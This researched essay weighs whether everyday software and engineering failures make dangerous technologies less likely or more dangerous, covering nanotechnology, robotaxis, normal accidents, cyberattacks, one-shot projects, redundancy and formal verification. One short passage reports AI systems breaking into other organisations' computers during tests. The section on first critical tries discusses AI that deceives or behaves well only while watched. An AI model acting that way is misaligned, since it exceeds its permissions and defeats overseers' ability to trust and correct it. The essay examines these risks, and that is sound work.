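Lanier argued that biotechnology and nanotechnology would themselves depend on large, changeable programs, which would make the evidence stronger. If that lowers L to 70%, the chance falls to about 7.2%. Failures inside the dangerous field itself could lower it much further. The calculation doesn't justify the initial estimate of 10%, and someone who started at one in a thousand should stay close to that.

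### Molecular nanotechnology

The gap in nanotechnology has stayed open, which challenges the expectation that gaps close suddenly. In 1986 Drexler predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* says Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, and calls Drexler's vision "largely unrealised".

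The work stalled at a basic step that chemists call mechanosynthesis, which means placing atoms mechanically and bonding them where the builder wants them. Researchers have pushed single atoms around on surfaces for more than three decades, but mostly to make flat structures. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article about the technique's possible use in cryonics, describes how people often dismissed the idea as chemically implausible after Drexler's dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley.

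In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported progress in placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes reversing the usual microscope arrangement, in which a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. The team stood molecules upright on a piece of silicon and moved a flat silicon chip above them, so each molecule served both as the microscope's tip and as a tool holding two carbon atoms. Working at four degrees above absolute zero, they removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, then brought the chip towards the molecule in tiny steps until a bond formed. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

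This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and lengthened some pairs into chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, their colleagues Blue, Morin and others (2026) worked on bare silicon without preparing a spot first. The same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of one germanium atom, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A small change in the tool thus replaced an unreliable operation with a dependable one, which is the kind of sudden local progress that Yudkowsky had in mind.

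The capability gap is still enormous. At 93% per step, the chance of completing nine steps without an error is about 52%, so longer builds will need a way to correct mistakes. So far the team has corrected errors only by removing stray silicon atoms, and it calls this work preliminary. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler's designs require more than a million operations a second. Ralph Merkle, a co-author of both papers, had earlier published simulations that Brown and Duguid did not find convincing as a route to a working device. He has now taken the first steps toward one, but the work is still very far from a machine that copies itself.

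The delay also shows a weakness in Hughes's idea. Electric companies had customers waiting beyond the reach of their wires, but nobody had a business waiting for assemblers, so the lag attracted little effort. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* asks why the military did not pay for the work. Its author once believed that a credible fear in 2001 of terrorists developing nanotechnology would probably have produced it by now, but he later changed his mind, partly after reading about the Manhattan Project. We don't know how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the work and how much from the lack of money.

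### Self-driving cars

A lack of money does not explain the delay in self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted self-driving cars for everyone within five years, according to Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012). Three years later Chris Urmson, who ran the project, gave Fortune (2015) a timeline of four years. He hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Most car executives at the time predicted a decade or more.

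The executives were closer to being right than the sceptics, although the sceptics had looked right for a decade. Waymo, as Google's project became, was giving only 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports company figures of 50,000 a week a year later and 500,000 by March 2026, a fiftyfold increase in under three years. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and it was in 15 by the end of October.

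Reliability also improved. Through June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police, but they did worse than humans in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

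The same cars still make mistakes that would embarrass a human driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 of them because a software defect had caused some to drive onto flooded roads, and that it stopped all freeway rides while it worked on how the cars behaved around construction zones. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* describes the return of freeway rides at the end of July. This is a small reverse salient. One lagging skill closed off a valuable part of the service, so the company concentrated on it and had a fix in about two months.

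Waymo's spread has been uneven and incomplete. eWeek had projected a million rides a week by early 2026, but Waymo reached half that. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, a record but only about 8% above the April peak. Nearly half of their miles there in the third quarter were without a passenger, and remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides. The group of Alphabet businesses that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on sales of $372 million, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips.

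By 2019 Urmson had left Google and become much more cautious. He expected robot cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. The first part of that forecast came true on schedule. He had watched self-driving cars fall short for years, which was far more useful to him than crashes in unrelated software, such as word processors, would have been.

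### What would count against uneven progress

A critic may object that the idea of uneven progress is empty if every outcome fits it. Nanotechnology stalled, while robotaxis stalled and then spread, yet both are counted as evidence for the idea.

The claim that gaps in capability close unevenly rules out that they tend to close together. We could test this by ranking fields by how badly their products worked in 1990 and seeing whether the worst have made the least progress since. If so, and if powerful technologies had usually waited until everyday ones became dependable, the sceptic's inference would be sound. Language software would have been among the worst in 1990, and it has since made some of the most dramatic progress of all. One field can't settle the matter, but it shows that the claim of uneven progress could have been wrong.

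The claim that gaps in capability close unevenly can't be used to predict a date. It gives no reason to think that assemblers are five years away, and anyone who treats it as one is forecasting without evidence.

People who argue that gaps close unevenly also need to be careful with their favourite examples, because surprises are remembered more than correct forecasts. Suppose experts say "fifty years" about 100 technologies, and five arrive within five years while 95 take decades. A history of famous mistakes will include only the five, and experts who were right 95 times will look foolish. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. Drexler, Kurzweil, Brin and, in his earlier forecasts, Urmson also expected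 technologies to arrive too soon.

A fairer test would use predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Programs were getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later a program reached about 70%, so the prediction had not yet been proved wrong when Yudkowsky wrote, with a year left.

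People who believe progress is uneven should answer a similar question by naming a gap they expect to close soon and a closely related one they expect to stay open.

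## The case that the failures are themselves the danger

The people in the last two sections disagree over what a crashed word processor shows about when dangerous technology will arrive. Joy was more interested in what it shows about the period after that technology arrives. Like Lanier, he had spent decades writing software, including the text editor vi and the Berkeley version of Unix. In 2000 he wrote that after 20 years of trying, he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted. He had always found software and hardware so fragile, and so obviously unable to think, that he expected intelligent machines only in the very distant future.

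Advances in hardware changed his mind about how far off the robots that Moravec described were. He came to expect that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough to build them. But his career had taught him that people "overestimate our design abilities", and he saw no sign that this would change. On this view, the failure to make even word processors reliable is a reason to be afraid of building replicators.

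Joy's conclusion follows only if someone can build a replicator without first achieving the reliability that word processors lack. Lanier doubted that anyone could. Joy answered that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones. Defences would be harder to build. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would protect living things from replicators, like an immune system. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from malfunctioning and attacking the living things it was meant to protect.

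A mistake can also make a technology more destructive than its builders intended. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

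### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them. He blamed a combination of two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system's design produces them, although they may be rare.

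His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves shut. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

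Perrow doubted that better management could prevent all such accidents. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, because no manual covers every combination of faults. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs strict central control because there is no time to improvise, and it is hard for an organisation to provide both. Adding safety devices can backfire too, since each one is another part that may interact with the others.

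Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic than Perrow. They found few serious accidents in work that was both complex and tightly coupled, and credited constant training and crews who set rank aside in an emergency. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity and it's easy to find complexity in a system after an accident.

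His distinction does explain why people put up with a buggy word processor. The program is complex but only loosely coupled to everything else, so when it crashes, the writer can restart it. Software of the same quality would be much more dangerous in a system where there is no time for a restart.

### How a society could become fragile

Perrow mostly wrote about single systems, such as a power station or a ship. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that a whole civilisation could have the same weakness. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim thinks a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing one, because useful inventions accumulate and come to depend on one another.

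Manheim's basic model uses the same arithmetic as the sceptic's 100-part machine, which fails about 63% of the time. The sceptic concludes that nobody will get such a machine to work. Manheim is thinking of working systems that people already need, so he reads the same figure as how often people might lose them.

He uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost either. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and programs on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock, and the neighbours have the same problem at the same time. Farmers can't easily go back to the old methods, because they have thrown out the equipment and the workers who understood it have left.

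Companies often don't know what they depend on. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but after the Japanese tsunami of 2011 they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Even a company that knows about such a risk will probably spend too little on preventing it, because the company can lose no more than its own value, while a failure that spreads also hurts others. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety may make the eventual failure worse. If small breakdowns become rare, engineers keep building on top of the hidden weakness, so far more depends on it when it finally fails.

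Manheim lists assumptions that, if false, would refute his argument. At least one critical system, such as food or communications, must keep becoming more efficient in ways that make it less resilient. Society must not become so rich that spare capacity is cheap, and weak points must stay hard to find. A failure can end in collapse only if it spreads from system to system, or hits many at once, after the simpler systems that could replace them are gone.

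He admits that computer networks are a partial counterexample, because engineers designed them to survive failures, but replies that the engineers planned for the failures they expected. That reply is reasonable, but the hypothesis is weak as a forecast. It holds that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Any event whose yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however small, is almost certain to happen eventually, so the hypothesis could be true even if no collapse came for ten thousand years.

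### How flaws become means of harm

Flaws can cause accidents, and people also look for flaws to exploit. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that complexity makes attack easier and defence harder. He expects attacks to keep developing faster than defences until a small group can destroy humanity, and he thinks that sooner or later one will. This is too quick, because it assumes that defenders never catch up. A reader replied that many people work hard to prevent such disasters and get no press, like the programmers who fixed the Y2K date bug before 2000.

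The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how much damage a few flaws can do. Attackers hid malicious code in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments identified the attackers as the Russian military. Inside a company, the code spread from computer to computer through a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, until someone leaked the agency's tool. The code also stole passwords, which let it reach computers without the flaw. It scrambled the data on each machine, and victims had no practical way to recover it. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion.

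NotPetya counts against Lanier's idea that bad software is humanity's insurance. The attackers needed only their own small program to work, and bad software elsewhere helped it spread. But Lanier could point out that another failure helped Maersk recover. Nearly all copies of the directory that the company's network needed were gone, and one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that office offline.

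A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike sells a program that protects computers from attackers, and its update made Windows crash on 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the bad file from each one by hand. As Perrow would have expected, the fault was in a safety device. Still, CrowdStrike reported within a week that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were running again. The outage shows that a fault shared by many machines can spread quickly, but that people can also repair it quickly when they can reach the machines.

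In 2026 AI systems found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including programs that experts had been examining for years. This could undermine Manheim's assumption that weak points stay hard to find, since companies can search their own products with the same tools. But companies remain exposed until they install a patch. Microsoft had released one for the Windows flaw three months before NotPetya, and many companies had not installed it. If AI speeds up the search for flaws while patching stays slow, attackers gain, but defenders may benefit more if companies can patch quickly.

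AI systems can also do damage that nobody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The systems were working fairly well, and the failure was in controlling them.

### Projects with only one try

CrowdStrike's customers could walk over to their computers to fix them, but *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is about cases where nobody can reach the system to fix it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more intelligent than people, and Murphy's law holds that anything that can go wrong will. In a one-shot project, the first serious failure ends the attempt, so nothing can be corrected afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks engineers get most things to work by trying again, and would achieve far less if they couldn't.

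One of his examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in July 1976. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it there, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. By 1982 the battery was wearing out, and in November they sent an update to keep it from running down too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander then couldn't receive further commands, including one to undo the mistake. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried for several months to restore contact before giving up, according to NASA JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*.

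Yudkowsky writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter, the craft that had carried the lander to Mars. This seems to be a slip, because NASA had shut the orbiter down in August 1980 (*On this day in space! Aug. 7, 1980*), and by 1982 the lander was transmitting directly to Earth (Earl Green's *Viking 1 shuts down*). The slip doesn't affect his point, which is that a mistake could break the engineers' means of correcting mistakes. Once that happened, the lander was as far out of reach as ever. He compares this to an aeroplane, which still has weight after it is given wings.

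Spacecraft controllers have made this kind of mistake more than once. The Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 after a typing error turned a routine command into one that switched off the system that kept it steady, according to Green's *Phobos 1 lost*. An error in a computer update in June 2006 led to NASA losing its Mars Global Surveyor that November, as Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reported. The staff had followed the standard procedures, which weren't good enough to catch the error.

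Viking 1 is a strange example of a doomed project, though. NASA planned a 90-day mission, and the lander worked for more than six years. It also survived its most dangerous one-shot stage, the landing, which NASA had never before attempted on Mars.

Mars Observer suits the argument better. NASA approved the mission in 1984, launched the probe in September 1992 and spent $813 million on it. It lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators could only infer the cause. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe prepared its engine for arrival.

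Yudkowsky uses this case to answer people who think that tests and good theory make a project safe. NASA understood the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes. It could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. The real flight differed from every test, and one of those differences caused the mission to fail. He thinks builders of a superintelligence would be in a far worse position, because they understand the inner workings of an AI system much less well than NASA understood valves.

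Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France built with the lessons of the First World War in mind. France expected any attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough to stop, but in 1940 the Germans got through faster than the French could respond. France could survive losing some battles, but it could not go back to 1929 and build the forts differently. Yudkowsky warns that a project can allow only one try even if its parts allow more, just as a shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times but may go bankrupt only once.

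A commenter on the essay pointed out that the German plan also had only one try, and it worked. Having only one try makes a failure permanent, but we can't infer from that how likely failure is. It also matters who has only one try, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Mars Observer had only one, but humanity survived its loss, and NASA later sent copies of several of its instruments to Mars on the Mars Global Surveyor. The analogy applies to a catastrophe only if the failure also leaves no one to try again.

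### How much non-fatal failures teach

Many researchers who worry about AI think Yudkowsky underrates what people can learn before the first critical try. Another commenter, habryka, collected some of their earlier statements below the essay. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what their builders intend), had accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get the first critical try right with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky's framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". Marks expected AI systems to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give people some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

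The third statement came from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that we can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone, but that this need not worry us if the disaster is very unlikely. For example, someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one try at not being poisoned, but the water is almost certainly safe. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising where mistakes do less harm. He thinks the main question is whether practice on weaker AI systems resembles the dangerous case closely enough.

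Carlsmith also thinks people could avoid some critical tries. If no single AI system is ever strong enough to defeat the rest of the world, people will be able to survive a mistake with one system. He is less hopeful about large groups of systems that might act together, because people may need some powerful systems to keep the others in check.

Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach something, and he credits NASA's earlier probes with getting Mars Observer as far as it did. But he argues that they won't teach enough, because every safe experiment involves an AI that can't yet kill everyone, and that condition will change. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Space probes don't have this problem, since a valve can't deliberately work better while engineers are watching it.

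In a reply below the essay, Marks agreed that there will be critical tries, but he expects work with weaker systems to lower the risk substantially. He thinks how much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how much this work would lower the risk. Space missions can't settle that question, because lessons from practice carried over to the Moon landing but fell short for Mars Observer.

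The risk also depends on the number of critical tries. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, guessed that a single try might fail a third of the time. At that rate, two independent tries would have about a 56% chance of at least one failure. He expected several tries, because each generation of AI might help to build the next. If so, surviving one would still leave the risk from the others.

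### Whether a technology will exist and whether it will be safe

Warnings based on today's software and engineering failures can confuse whether a powerful technology will exist with whether it will be safe if it does. The chance of a disaster within some period is the chance that the technology exists, multiplied by the chance that it goes disastrously wrong if it does. Present failures may lower the first probability and raise the second.

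In the last section's example, a buggy word processor lowered the chance that a technology was near from 10% to 9.5%. Suppose we also take the bugs as evidence that the technology's builders are careless, and so raise the chance of disaster if they succeed from 20% to 40% (these numbers are also invented). The overall risk then rises from 2% to 3.8%, and Joy's alarm makes sense. But if powerful technologies usually arrive only after ordinary software has become reliable, the chance that the technology is near drops to 2.2%, as in the section's other example. The overall risk then falls from 2% to about 0.9%, and Lanier's reassurance makes more sense.

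Lanier could go further and argue that if nobody can build a replicator until software is reliable, the people who finally build one will have solved the problem that worried Joy, and the crashes of 2000 will be a poor guide to their work. This would only partly answer the worry, because reliable software does whatever its builders designed it to do, and they may design a weapon. Joy had noticed this himself. He had always assumed that more reliable software would make the world safer, but he could imagine coming to believe the opposite and having to stop his work.

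Yudkowsky has to explain why ignorance would stop developers from building a safe superintelligence but not a dangerous one. Someone with no idea how to make an immortality virus, to use his example, won't make one at all, safe or unsafe. His comparison with early metallurgists suggests an answer. They made useful alloys by mixing, heating and recording what worked, long before anyone understood the crystals inside. Developers can make AI more capable in the same way, because a failed attempt costs only money and the next one may succeed. They can't always learn safety this way, because a safety failure may leave no one alive to learn from it.

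## Whether unreliable software is a limit or a choice

Lanier and Joy drew opposite conclusions from bad software, but both expected it to stay bad. Lanier asked whether the difficulty comes from human error or from the nature of software itself. If software is bad mainly because people won't pay for anything better, a laboratory or an army that badly needed a reliable program could probably get one. Word processor crashes would then be poor evidence of what such an organization can build.

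### The arithmetic of voting

A chain of n parts that must all work, each with reliability r, works with probability r^n. For the earlier machine, with 100 parts at 99%, that is about 37%. If the builder installs three copies of every part and adds a device that takes the majority answer, a set of three fails only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails independently with probability p, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%, and the whole chain works about 97% of the time.

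This calculation assumes that the three copies never fail for the same reason. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a power cut or a design mistake that all three copies share. If a tenth of each part's failures have a shared cause, all three copies fail together 0.1% of the time, and the chain works only about 88% of the time. Adding more copies would hardly help, because even with a thousand copies of each part, the shared faults alone would limit the chain to working about 90% of the time.

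The calculation also assumes a perfect voting device. Von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of 1952 lectures published in 1956. If the voter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a set of three fails with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). If the voters were wrong 1% of the time, as often as the parts, our chain would work about 36% of the time, slightly less often than without voting.

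Von Neumann showed that a builder can still keep errors under control if the components are reliable enough. His first method was impractical because the number of components roughly tripled with every step of a calculation. For 160 steps, he noted, it would exceed the supposed number of electrons in the universe. His second method replaced each wire with a bundle. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carried a signal, the machine treated it as a "yes", and if at most 7% did, as a "no". Extra components cleaned up the signal before errors could build up. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, whose basic components failed once in every 200 operations, would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for about eight hours between errors. With 25% more wires, it would be about 1,600 times as reliable.

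Von Neumann considered this impractical for the technology of his day. But it shows that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts, so the 37% figure alone doesn't support the sceptic's claim of a limit. The method works only if errors in a bundle of wires stay independent, so his design shuffles the wires between stages. He also assumed that every component fails at a constant rate whatever has happened before, which he admitted was unrealistic.

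### Programs that fail together

Since identical copies of a program share every mistake, computer scientists in the 1970s proposed having separate teams write programs from the same specification, then running them all and taking the majority answer. They called this N-version programming and hoped that different people would make different mistakes.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their answers with those of a program they trusted.

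Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Some checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer has rounded the numbers. The student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same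 mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

Knight and Leveson also warned against generalizing too far from one small program, and said that voting might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these supporters had misdescribed it.

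AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding tools from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one sometimes contains them.

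Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, so voting made the programs about three times as reliable. If the failures had been independent, I calculate from the same failure rates that a group of three would have failed about 0.3 times on average, an improvement of more than a thousand times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

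So redundancy is a much weaker remedy for bad design than for worn-out parts. It works better when a system can simply stop, which a spacecraft can't do in the middle of a launch. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. This works even if the programs make mistakes, as long as they aren't both wrong in the same way.

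### What the Space Shuttle's software cost

NASA got reliable software for the Space Shuttle mainly by making fewer mistakes and catching more of them. *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 Fast Company article by Fishman, reports that the last three versions of the 420,000-line program had one error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. Fishman says, without giving a source, that a commercial program of similar complexity would have had 5,000.

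The methods were rather dull. The team spent about a third of its effort before anybody wrote code, and its specifications ran to 40,000 pages. A change that let the Shuttle navigate by satellite took 6,366 lines of code and 2,500 pages of specification. One group wrote the code while another, under a different manager, tried to break it. When somebody found a mistake, the team looked for the same mistake elsewhere. After a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm from moving, the programmers found eight other places with the same kind of calculation, one of which could have cut off communication through the main antenna.

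Fishman also called the software "bug-free", which was too generous. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how NASA sometimes flew with known errors that it considered tolerable risks. Orr (2015), who analysed errors that had put crews in danger, cites a NASA estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance of a software error during ascent destroying the Shuttle and killing the crew despite their ejection seats. But NASA put the total risk of losing the Shuttle and its crew on that flight at 1 in 12, so by this estimate software errors during ascent accounted for only about 2% of the danger.

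The Shuttle also shows that redundancy can cause problems. Four computers ran identical software and checked each other's results, and a fifth ran different software in case all four failed. On 10 April 1981, shortly before the first launch, a small timing error prevented the fifth computer from synchronising with the others, and NASA postponed the launch by two days. By the mid-1990s the backup had never had to take over in flight, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

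All this took about 260 people and $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line. At the same rate, maintaining a word processor with ten million lines would cost about $830 million a year, or around $8 for each user if 100 million people used it. The real figure would probably be higher, because large programs have more ways to go wrong, and a word processor has to run on millions of differently equipped computers, while the Shuttle team wrote for one spacecraft. Still, the price alone doesn't make a reliable word processor impossible.

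Customers might object more to the pace. They would have to wait years for new features, and few would choose a program for its low error rate, which they can't see when they buy it. Software companies know this. In 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features, which suggests they had not been doing so. That same year Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, reported that about 1% of the bugs in its software caused half of all the errors users encountered. When so few bugs cause so many errors, a company can prevent a lot of crashes fairly cheaply.

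I think this is good evidence that much of the unreliability in consumer software is a choice. It is weaker evidence that anyone can buy Shuttle quality. The team had spent some twenty years on one program, and a rival with the same budget would have lacked the team's records and experienced staff. NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* lists morale and an unstable workforce among the project's problems, especially between 1993 and 1998.

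### Proving a program correct

Another way to get reliable software is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A second program checks the proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced such a proof for a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what all other programs may do.

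The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, much of it spent building tools that others could reuse. The team estimated that a similar kernel and its proof would together take about eight person-years, roughly twice the effort needed for an ordinary kernel without a proof.

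The seL4 kernel is about a fiftieth the size of the Shuttle's program, and a word processor running on it could still crash. But the kernel can stop a fault in one program from spreading to another. In a US military research project, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional hackers access to a less important part of its computer. The hackers could not get from there to the flight controls.

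The proof also has limits. It assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification describes the right behavior, and no one can remove the second assumption. The original version also assumed that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions, but researchers later removed that assumption for some processors.

Cost has kept formal verification rare, and AI may change that. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, and the models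 didn't have to write the specifications.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that a model that often gets proofs wrong can still be useful here, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can keep trying until one passes. An unreliable program can now help produce a reliable one, which weakens the argument from everyday failures in a way that Lanier could not easily have foreseen. This method works only when people can write down exactly what they want a program to do, and for many programs they can't.

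### The best case for a real limit

That difficulty was central to *No Silver Bullet* (1986), a paper by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as clumsy programming languages and slow machines, from the essential ones, by which he meant deciding exactly what a program should do and designing something that does it. Real programs are complicated because they have to fit a world of laws, habits and older machines, and have to change as that world changes. Simplifying them too much would leave out what makes them useful.

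Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. He reasoned that if accidental difficulties take up less than nine-tenths of the work, removing all of them can't make programmers ten times as productive. For example, if writing code is half of the work and an AI system does it instantly, the other half remains, so the project goes only twice as fast.

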